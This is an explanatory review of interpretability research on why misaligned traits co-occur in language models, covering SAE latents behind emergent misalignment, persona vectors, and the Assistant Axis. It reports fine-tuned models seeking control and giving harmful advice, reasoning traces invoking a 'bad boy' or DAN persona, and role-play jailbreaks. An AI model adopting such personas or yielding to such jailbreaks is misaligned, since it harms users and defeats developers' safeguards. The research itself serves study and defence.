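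Fine-tuning on different datasets also strengthened different latents. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement latent. These differences partly matched the models' behaviour. Latent #55 has the strongest effect on absurd answers, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. However, Wang and colleagues compared only one training run per dataset, and they describe the evidence as suggestive.

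Models trained on insecure code also expressed a desire for control more often, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of the models' behavioural profiles matched the one produced by steering with any single latent.

This counts against the simplest version of the character account, in which all bad data selects the same villain. If it did, every misaligned model should resemble GPT-4o steered with #10, apart from differences in strength. A version in which different data selects different characters fits better, as it did for the EMERGE profiles. But that version could explain almost any profile if researchers are free to choose the characters afterwards. A better test would measure the profile of each latent, use the latents active in a new model to predict its behavior, and check the prediction.

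Retraining also separated behaviours that had appeared together. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good data. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%. Even after longer retraining, though, the model given health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so it kept some of the narrow habit that had caused the broad misalignment.

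The clearest case of one latent moving two traits together comes from Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They point out that the latents that change most in fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They therefore estimated each latent's effect on the answers that a model had actually given:

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

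Here d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation on the prompt, and ā is its average over many prompts. The vector g measures how small changes in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The estimate is large when moving along d would make the answer more likely and the activation is already much further along d than average.

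Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to two models, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on wrong health information and one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they compared good and bad answers to the same prompts, and the same latent ranked first both times. Steering an aligned model with this latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other latent they tested.

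They call this latent "provocative". It is most active on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive and extreme language. A tendency towards extreme language would be enough to explain the link, because it could turn a mild opinion into a violent one and polite agreement into enthusiastic endorsement. The model need not represent a particular kind of person, such as a demagogue who calls for violence and flatters supporters.

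Bad traits could also rise together because something that suppresses all of them has weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents that became less active in the misaligned models. The latent whose activity fell most is especially active at the start of the assistant's responses and on explanatory web pages, some of which closely resemble ChatGPT's writing. Strengthening this latent reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, while less than 1% of their answers were incoherent.

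Many of the latents that could restore good behaviour in this way had little effect when OpenAI weakened them in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas latent #10 causes it. If so, some bad traits may move together more because the model has partly lost a good character than because it has gained a bad one.

### Reinforcement learning and the "bad boy" persona

A language model instructed to give bad answers wrote the responses in all these datasets, so fine-tuning on them might just copy that model's bad character, word by word. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Another model gave higher scores for insecure code, or for wrong advice about health, law or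 cars.

Reinforcement learning also made the models misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. One of the runs on health advice failed because the model never learned to earn high rewards. A reward score contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

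The chains of thought seem to support this. Before training, o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training, it sometimes mentioned a different character. In one chain of thought about gender roles, the model planned to answer as a "bad boy persona" and then gave a sexist reply. Others mentioned an "edgy persona", or AntiGPT and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), two characters known from jailbreaks. Models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned such characters on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct ones.

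These mentions are striking because nobody told the models to play a character. However, they show only that the character and the bad answers appear together. A model already likely to give an offensive answer might mention a fitting character before giving it. One could test this by removing or replacing the mention and checking whether the answer changes.

The reinforcement learning result is also compatible with separate mechanisms. A model that learns from scores has to start with behaviour it can already produce, but that behaviour could be a collection of separate bad habits. The SAE gives more direct evidence that a direction responding to the speech of bad characters existed before GPT-4o became a chatbot, because the SAE's latents come from the base model. But Wang and colleagues steered only chat models, so their experiments don't show whether this direction already linked the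 same traits in the base model or whether later training created some of the links.

### Similar latents in smaller open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, looked for similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and compared activations just before the model begins its answer. They then took the 200 SAE latents whose directions were most similar to the overall change and chose ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment, partly by steering the models on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.

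Many of the latents resemble those in GPT-4o. One in Llama activates on DAN jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it makes the model talk about causing a nuclear meltdown. Latents in Qwen activate on fictional villains such as Sauron, on cruelty and on sarcasm. Others are harder to see as characters. One of the ten in Llama activates on requests for nonsense, and one in Qwen activates on malicious code injected into websites and databases.

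Removing the ten latents from one layer of each model reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it, so the misalignment depended partly on these latents. The rest could come from other latents, other layers or mechanisms that the SAE doesn't capture.

The measurements also suggest that the ten latents account for only a small part of the overall change. Arditi and Chen measured the cosine of the angle between each latent's direction and the overall change, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The highest value was 0.134 in Llama and 0.141 in Qwen. These are well above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. But the squared cosines of the ten latents add up to only about 0.11 in Llama and 0.09 in Qwen, so if the ten directions were perpendicular to each other,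 they would account for about a tenth of the squared length of the change.

Training the models again from different random starts gave similar results. Across three runs, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama were the same, including all ten that Arditi and Chen had chosen. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the ten they had chosen.

Many of the chosen latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. This is harder to reconcile with the explanation that bad data selects a bad character, and Arditi and Chen found it surprising. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these latents and that any fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. That would fit the evidence about protective latents in GPT-4o.

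Arditi and Chen trained their main SAEs on a mixture of pretraining text, chatbot conversations and a little misaligned data. In an early comparison, an SAE trained only on pretraining text yielded far fewer latents relevant to misalignment. This could mean that chat training does much to shape these representations. But Wang and colleagues also used only pretraining text, and they found their latents with an SAE 16 times larger, trained on more than 200 times as much text. Arditi and Chen's smaller SAE may have failed to capture the relevant latents.

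### Selection effects and missing circuits

Wang and colleagues chose their ten latents for causing misalignment on 44 prompts and measured the effect on the same prompts, so some of the latents' apparent strength may come from the selection. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on four open models and found that steering with random latents almost never caused coherent misalignment, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

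The search for latents averaged over nine misaligned models, which favours latents that many datasets strengthen over those specific to one. It also kept only latents that cause misalignment. We therefore can't tell from the results how many of GPT-4o's latents move several traits at once, or whether harmless traits such as warmth and talkativeness are coupled in the same way.

The results also do not show how the latents produce behaviour. Latent #10 might activate a representation of a villain that determines every answer, or separate mechanisms for insults and illegal advice might each respond to the same direction. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited understanding of how the latents affect behaviour, and that improving it may require work on circuits.

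Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o can become misaligned through more than one mechanism. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned it on wrong answers written by people. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, mostly when they had also become incoherent, but latent #10 was barely active in them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to block the route that the latents provide. They used a similar search to find latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control misalignment, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with an added penalty:

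penalty = λ × Σ max(0, z_k − z_k′)²

Here z_k is the activation of latent k in the model being trained, z_k′ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For latents that promote misalignment, the penalty applies only when training increases their activation. For latents that are less active in misaligned models, z_k and z_k′ are swapped, so the penalty applies only when training decreases their activation.

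Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents using one set of prompts and measured misalignment on another, which avoids the selection problem. They used bad financial advice to find the latents, but blocking them reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad data. The models still learned the narrow task almost as well, with a relative loss of about 4%. A model can therefore learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

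But when they trained the model for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other latents or layers with a similar function. The mixed account predicts this if the blocked latents select a character whose traits the model can also produce in other ways. It would also happen if the model had several bad characters and training shifted it from one to another.

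## Angles between trait directions and the side effects of steering

Unlike an SAE latent, a persona vector represents a trait that the experimenter chose in advance, so researchers can extract vectors for several traits and measure the angle between any two. If traits move together because their directions overlap, these angles should predict the side effects of steering. So far they do so only roughly, and traits can still move together after experimenters make their directions perpendicular.

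### How to extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and other groups have since applied it to new traits. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each under ten instructions, five that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.

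A judge model then rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, which removed cases where Qwen ignored the instruction. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the altruistic responses and for the others in the remaining pairs. Each layer has its own vector, and they used the one from layer 20 of 28.

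In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $100 with another, Qwen gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered with the vector.

The filter checks only the trait the experimenter named. If the altruistic responses are also warmer, longer or more emotional than the others, those differences become part of v. Two persona vectors can therefore overlap either because the model uses one representation for both traits, or because instructions to show one trait also tend to bring out the other.

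### From an angle to a side effect

Suppose two traits have directions of length 1 in a residual stream with only two numbers, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is a · b = 0.6. Steering with a strength of 10 along a adds (10, 0) to the stream, and the projection onto b rises by

(10, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 6

The experimenter wanted to change only the first trait, but the stream has also moved 6 units in the direction of the second.

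One can prevent this by subtracting from a the part that lies along b. This leaves (0.64, −0.48), and rescaling it to length 1 gives a′ = (0.8, −0.6). A push of 10 along a′ adds (8, −6), which leaves the projection onto b unchanged, since 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 0, and still raises the projection onto a by 8.

The second trait may still change, because b is only the average difference between two sets of responses, and later layers may respond to a different direction. If the component that produces the second trait responds only to the first number, it receives 8 from the corrected push, almost as much as the original 10. The traits can also be linked through the text itself. A model's earlier words affect what it writes next, so a rude opening sentence makes a hostile second one more likely, whatever the angle between the rudeness and hostility directions.

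A large overlap between two trait directions doesn't guarantee that steering along one will have a large side effect on the other, because later layers may make little use of the part the two directions share.

### Vectors that are only roughly independent

Most work on these angles uses the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each end of each trait from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two neuroticism vectors, for example, are called Nervous and Calm.

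Feng and colleagues describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning close to perpendicular. This is hard to square with some of the cosines they report between different traits:

- Calm and Dependable: 0.751
- Outgoing and Careless: 0.635
- Nervous and Careless: 0.601
- Calm and Careless: −0.714.

Their defence is that the side effects are small. When they steered the model with the Nervous vector at strength 2, its nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The side effect of 15.4 points was 18% of the main effect of 83.8 points.

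That is much less than the 60% expected if behaviour simply followed the projections. The Careless vector itself raised the carelessness score to 83.8 at strength 1. If the two vectors are about equally long, steering with Nervous at strength 2 pushes the model 1.2 times as far along the Careless direction as that, but with far less effect. Carelessness would then depend mostly on the part of the Careless vector that Nervous doesn't share.

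The Nervous and Careless vectors also had opposite effects on compliance with harmful requests. Feng and colleagues found that the model complied 25.3% of the time without steering, 29.1% with the Careless vector and 21.1% with the Nervous vector. These changes are small, but the two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, and if the part they share were responsible, both should have changed compliance in the same direction.

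Feng and colleagues also tested independence directly by steering with the Outgoing vector at a fixed strength while varying the strength of the Compassionate vector. Each unit of Compassionate strength changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. The result held across five neighbouring layers, but it covers only one of the 40 pairs that combine different traits. Extraversion was also already at about 85 out of 100, so it had limited room to rise.

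The same problem makes other couplings hard to detect. Calm and Dependable have the largest overlap on the list, but the unsteered model scored 96.1 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, so steering towards one could hardly raise the other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits in two open models, also found that the effect of steering with two traits at once depends on whether the model shows them by default. Steering mostly amplified exaggerated and undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and impoliteness. Side effects of steering are therefore easiest to detect in traits that developers have trained the model not to show.

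### Making the directions perpendicular

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Feng and colleagues. They took directions for the Big Five in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, removed the overlap between them in several ways, and measured the side effects again. With each direction, they steered the model towards and away from the trait, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits.

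The table shows the results for LLaMA after the strictest symmetrical correction, which made every pair of directions perpendicular. Each number is the score when steering towards the trait minus the score when steering away from it, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
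| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

Steering for openness changed extraversion slightly more than it changed openness. After the correction, each direction's largest side effect averaged 2.9 points across the five directions, down from 3.1. In Ministral, this average fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Ministral's neuroticism direction barely changed neuroticism (0.7 points before the correction and −0.1 after), but it lowered extraversion by more than a point both times.

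Bhandari and colleagues conclude that making trait directions perpendicular doesn't make the traits behave independently. This counts against a simple version of the separate-circuits account, in which side effects come only from overlapping directions. However, their correction leaves some overlap between the directions.

The symmetrical method moves all the directions by as little as possible to make them perpendicular. In the two-number example, it would turn a and b away from each other by about 18 degrees each, but the new a would still have a cosine of 0.32 with the original b. A push of 10 along the new a would raise the projection onto the original b by 3.2. If the original b was a good estimate of the direction the model uses for the second trait, the correction removes only about half of the unwanted push.

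Another of the paper's methods removes overlap more strictly, by taking the directions in order and subtracting from each everything that lies along the earlier ones. This sharply reduced some side effects in LLaMA. Steering for agreeableness changed conscientiousness by 0.67 points instead of 2.78, and neuroticism by −1.00 instead of −3.11, while the effect on agreeableness itself fell only from 3.67 to 2.67. But the method also reversed some directions, so that steering "towards" conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. In Ministral, the side effects of agreeableness hardly changed. Overlap probably explains part of the coupling in LLaMA but doesn't seem to explain much of it in Ministral.

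The measurements may also exaggerate the coupling. The values in each row of the table are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, which matches the number of questions about the steered trait in a standard 44-item questionnaire. Each row therefore seems to rest on only eight to ten questions, all about the steered trait. A judge who reads an answer about trying new styles of painting has little evidence about extraversion except the answer's tone.

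The trait definitions overlap too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) includes scoring instructions in which the judge looks for "positive affect" as a sign of extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of neuroticism. A vector that only made the model more cheerful would change both scores.

A model's tone can also differ from its behavior. Sun and Zhang made a forgiveness vector and tested it in games where the other player had betrayed the model's trust. Stronger steering raised the judge's ratings for forgiveness but made the model's choices less forgiving. The model talked at length about rebuilding confidence while sending the other player cautious amounts of about $30. When two traits move together in a judge's scores, the link may therefore be partly between ways of talking.

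Angles can't explain the asymmetries in the table, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. Steering for agreeableness raised extraversion by 2.44 points, but steering for extraversion raised agreeableness by only 1.25. The difference could come from later layers, from the different questions in each row, or from a real asymmetry between the traits, as Hunter and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

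Removing the overlap also made LLaMA's answers less fluent, under both the milder and the strict corrections. When steering towards extraversion, removing it lowered fluency from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5. Bhandari and colleagues infer that the shared part of the directions helps the model write fluent and expressive text. If so, some of the overlap may have more to do with producing normal conversation than with personality.

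*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more success in controlling traits independently. Its method finds the trait vectors one after another, accounting for how the earlier vectors have already shifted the activations. The resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular and allowed independent control of several Big Five traits at once. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bhandari and colleagues, because the traits may still be linked in the model, with later vectors compensating for the side effects of earlier ones.

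### Do the overlaps match human personality?

If the character account is right, traits that go together in people, or in writing about people, should also overlap in a model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues published the cosines for all ten pairs of Big Five traits, so we can compare them with correlations between the same traits in human questionnaires.

The human figures here come from three studies that used different questionnaires. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* provides the Chinese correlations, *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* the Greek ones, and *Who excels in online learning in Japan?* the Japanese ones.

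| Pair of traits | Model (cosine) | Chinese sample | Greek sample | Japanese sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, openness | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness, openness | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness, openness | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
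| Extraversion, conscientiousness | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism, conscientiousness | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Neuroticism, extraversion | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Neuroticism, openness | −0.48 | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Neuroticism, agreeableness | −0.55 | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

A cosine and a correlation measure different things, so the signs and relative sizes matter more than the exact values. The match looks very good at first. Neuroticism has a negative cosine with each of the other four traits, whose cosines with each other are all at least slightly positive, and the human correlations have the same signs. Across the ten pairs, the model's cosines correlate with the human correlations at 0.92 for the Chinese sample, 0.80 for the Greek one and 0.85 for the Japanese one.

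Nearly all of this agreement arises because neuroticism is the only one of the five traits whose high end is undesirable. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, makes every number in the table positive or zero. The correlations then fall to 0.36, −0.16 and −0.13, and with only ten pairs, none of these is clearly different from zero. The model's directions reflect that desirable traits go together, but they don't reliably show which ones go together most.

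People show the broad pattern too. *The General Factor of Personality* (2010) combined 212 samples totalling 144,117 people and found support for broader factors above the Big Five. The broadest factor psychologists have proposed combines the socially desirable ends of all five traits. Bhandari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered a model towards openness, which also raised extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered neuroticism. They describe this as movement along a broader social axis.

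A shared axis like this fits the character account, since a model could have learned what a well-adjusted person is like. But it would also appear if the model had only learned to distinguish pleasant text from unpleasant text, without representing a person. The details of the pattern are therefore more informative than the signs, and two trait pairs differ from the human data in all three samples.

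Neuroticism and openness are almost unrelated in people but strongly opposed in the model. One of the published examples suggests how this might happen. When asked about painting, a model steered away from openness said that it preferred familiar methods because it was "not very good at trying new things". A person with low openness may be content with routine, but this answer makes the preference for routine sound like it comes from a lack of confidence.

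The second pair is extraversion and conscientiousness, which go together in all three human samples but have a cosine close to zero in the model. When Bhandari and colleagues steered LLaMA for conscientiousness, extraversion fell. Feng and colleagues found that the Outgoing direction in Qwen overlaps heavily with the Careless direction, which is also the opposite of the human pattern. Ministral is an exception, since steering for either trait raised the other.

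Feng and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to a stereotype in the training text, in which outgoing people are impulsive and inattentive to detail. That would be consistent with the character account, because a model learns from text about people. But a stereotype proposed after the fact can explain almost any mismatch. A proper test would be to measure how often the two traits appear together in the training data and predict the angle from that.

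Other pairs of traits match in more than sign. Neurotic people tend to be less conscientious, and Feng and colleagues found the same link between Nervous and Careless. The link also appeared when Bhandari, Fay and colleagues steered a model away from conscientiousness and asked how it would tackle an essay. The model generated a plan to copy something from the internet and play video games, followed by panicked text about failing.

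The human benchmark is uncertain. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness is 0.64 in the Greek sample and 0.29 in the Japanese one, so a model could match one population and not another. *The Illusion of Debiasing* and Hunter and colleagues compared models' behaviour directly with human data, and both found only a limited resemblance.

### Whether a combination is the sum of its traits

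Characters have several traits at once, so another way to study them is to extract a direction for a combination of traits and check whether the directions for the individual traits add up to it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's psychology, such as checking ideas for internal logic and generating new possibilities. Psychologists dispute this scheme, but the paper uses it only as a set of labels.

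Zai and colleagues had a model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. Three smaller models then played each character and answered a questionnaire that scored the eight styles. The direction for a style was the average activation for the ten highest-scoring characters minus the average for the ten lowest. For a combination of two styles, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and did the same.

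They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought the two single directions as close as possible to the joint one:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The joint direction has length 1, so the part left over after fitting it with the two single directions has length 0 for a perfect fit and close to 1 for a random direction. Over 12 combinations, this leftover length averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. Squaring 0.38 gives 0.14, so the two single directions typically account for about 86% of the joint direction's squared length in Llama.

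Some of this fit is automatic, so it is weaker evidence that characters are sums of traits than it seems. Characters with the highest sum of two trait scores often score high on both traits, so the same characters can contribute to both the joint direction and the single-trait directions. Zai and colleagues also haven't tested whether the fitted sum changes behaviour the same way as the joint direction.

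Reconstructing a joint direction from two styles unrelated to it left a remainder of 0.77 in Llama and Qwen and 0.38 in Gemma. In Llama, the two unrelated directions therefore accounted for about 41% of the joint direction's squared length, so directions for different styles must have a large part in common. That part could be something general about personality, such as social desirability, or it could come from how the experimenters made the directions, since each compares two groups of role-played characters.

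### Contrasts that start from described characters

The last possibility points to the main weakness of persona vectors as evidence about why traits move together. To extract one, the experimenter prompts the model to act like a certain kind of person or behave in a certain way, and records how its activations change. If the model plays a careless person as nervous too, the Careless vector will contain some nervousness. This overlap shows that the model has learned which traits go together in characters, which hardly anyone doubts, but not that it uses what it learned when it hasn't been prompted to play a part, for example when fine-tuning on insecure code makes it malicious.

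The angles in Qwen may also partly reflect how Claude portrays careless people, because Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the contrasting instructions. When they used smaller models to write the instructions, the resulting vectors still controlled LLaMA-3-8B's personality well, scoring 8.93 out of 10 with the smallest model, compared with 9.60 with Claude. These scores don't show whether the angles between the vectors stayed the same.

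Bhandari and colleagues avoided role-play instructions by using a dataset of text labeled high or low on each trait. But the dataset can have the same problem. If its highly open speakers are also cheerful, the difference between the high and low averages for openness will include cheerfulness.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) shows that a trait direction can be much better for recognising a character than for controlling behaviour. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and explain its answers. They put these explanations into the prompt as character descriptions and recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions, such as what the primary colours are. Then they used linear regression to find the direction in the activations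 that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait.

The directions for different traits overlapped little, unlike those of Bhandari and colleagues. The method used to find the directions may explain this difference. A difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes two groups, but regression can give less weight to features that merely accompany the trait. The angle between two trait directions therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

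These directions worked well for detecting traits. They also separated adjectives that describe the high and low ends of each trait, although those adjectives were not in the data used to find the directions. They were much less effective for controlling the model's behavior. Steering for extraversion changed which statements the model chose from a list of ten, but it had limited influence on open-ended answers. Other information in the prompt, such as a character description, could easily override the steering.

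Perhaps the model follows a description through mechanisms that the trait directions don't capture. The directions would then reflect what the model has inferred about a character without being the main cause of its behavior. But the steering may also have been too weak. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Sun and Zhang steered throughout the response and saw clear changes in open-ended answers.

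Sun and Zhang also found some evidence that persona vectors represent more than general knowledge about a trait. They made a second vector from cases where the model expected other players to be altruistic. This vector changed the model's predictions about others more than the original altruism vector did. If the original vector represented only the concept of altruism, it should have affected the model's answers about itself and its predictions about others roughly equally. The model seems to distinguish, at least partly, between being altruistic and expecting altruism from someone else.

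The objection is weaker for the SAE latents in GPT-4o, because Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on ordinary pretraining text and chose latents by how their activations changed after fine-tuning. A similar check for persona vectors would be to fine-tune a model on one trait, without describing any character, and compare how far its activations shift along the other traits' vectors with how much its behaviour shifts toward those traits. Extracting the vectors at different points in pretraining could show when the overlaps first appear, which is a separate question.

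## Directions for whole characters and the Assistant role

On the character account, fine-tuning on one trait changes the model's whole character, and the other traits follow. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found vectors for hundreds of characters. These vectors differ most in how much the character resembles the Assistant, the helpful persona that chat models adopt by default. Many traits change along this direction. But the Assistant is partly a product of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, so its traits may go together because developers reinforced them together, whether or not those traits go together in people.

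### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Under each instruction, the models answered 240 questions, such as what they thought of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed responses that didn't fit the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over responses in which the model fully became the character, and separately over those in which it still called itself an AI. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

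They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Only 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variance between characters. But character is a fairly small part of what the activations represent. On 18,777 ordinary chatbot responses, the components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, and the rest probably reflects the responses' content and wording.

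The first direction is nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the positions of the roles along it. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. The default Assistant is only 0.03 from the evaluators' end, on a scale where the roles run from 0 to 1. On the next nine directions, it is at least 0.27 from either end. The second direction varies more between models. In Qwen and Llama it runs from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, such as teenagers, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

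This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis as

v = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

At the middle layer of each model, its cosine with the first principal component is above 0.71.

They also repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits. Four directions in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama, accounted for 70% of the variance. The main direction runs from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. Many traits therefore overlap, as the character account predicts. As with the Big Five, though, the model might only be distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Writing style could also explain part of the pattern, because bards and prophets use florid language and consultants write plain reports.

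### Moving a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues first tested the axis's effect by steering models that were playing roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. Steered away from the Assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Steered further, it identified itself as C-17 and described praying to the god of the code.

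Qwen usually took on a human identity, Gemma tended to take on a nonhuman one, and Llama was evenly split between the two. At the highest steering strengths, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical.

Steering along the axis also changes how often a model gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering away raised the rate only slightly, although it had limited room to rise.

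Another experiment shows that moving away from the Assistant makes bad traits possible, but which traits appear depends on which character the model moves toward. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play one of the 275 roles for a turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. But angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, and demons gave more harmful answers.

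Models can also move away from the Assistant role without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed their emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The position seems to depend more on the current message than on a lasting change of character, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

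To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. With v scaled to length 1, it changes the residual stream to

h' = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

where τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, capping adds 2v, and if h · v is 8, it changes nothing. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is about the Assistant's average, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. They chose the settings partly for their results on these same measures, so the effect on new jailbreaks could be smaller.

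Capping didn't always stop the role-play. When a user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, the capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The model could therefore play the role without the harmful behaviour that normally came with it, which fits the mixed account better than the simplest character account. But the main test of capping measured only harmfulness and ability, so it can't show whether capping also reduces traits such as bitterness and flippancy.

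### Distance from a trained role

Post-training rewards models for being calm, honest and helpful, so anything that weakens its effects could weaken all three traits in the Assistant, even if the model has no representation of a person who lacks them. Similarly, a waiter may drop the patience, the smile and the uniform at the end of a shift because the job required them, and we learn little about the waiter's personality from the change.

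Base models can be used to check this because they haven't had this training. Lu and colleagues ran responses generated by the chat version of Gemma through the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. The base model therefore distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it processes the same responses. But because the chat model generated them, the result doesn't show that the base model would produce the same combinations of traits itself.

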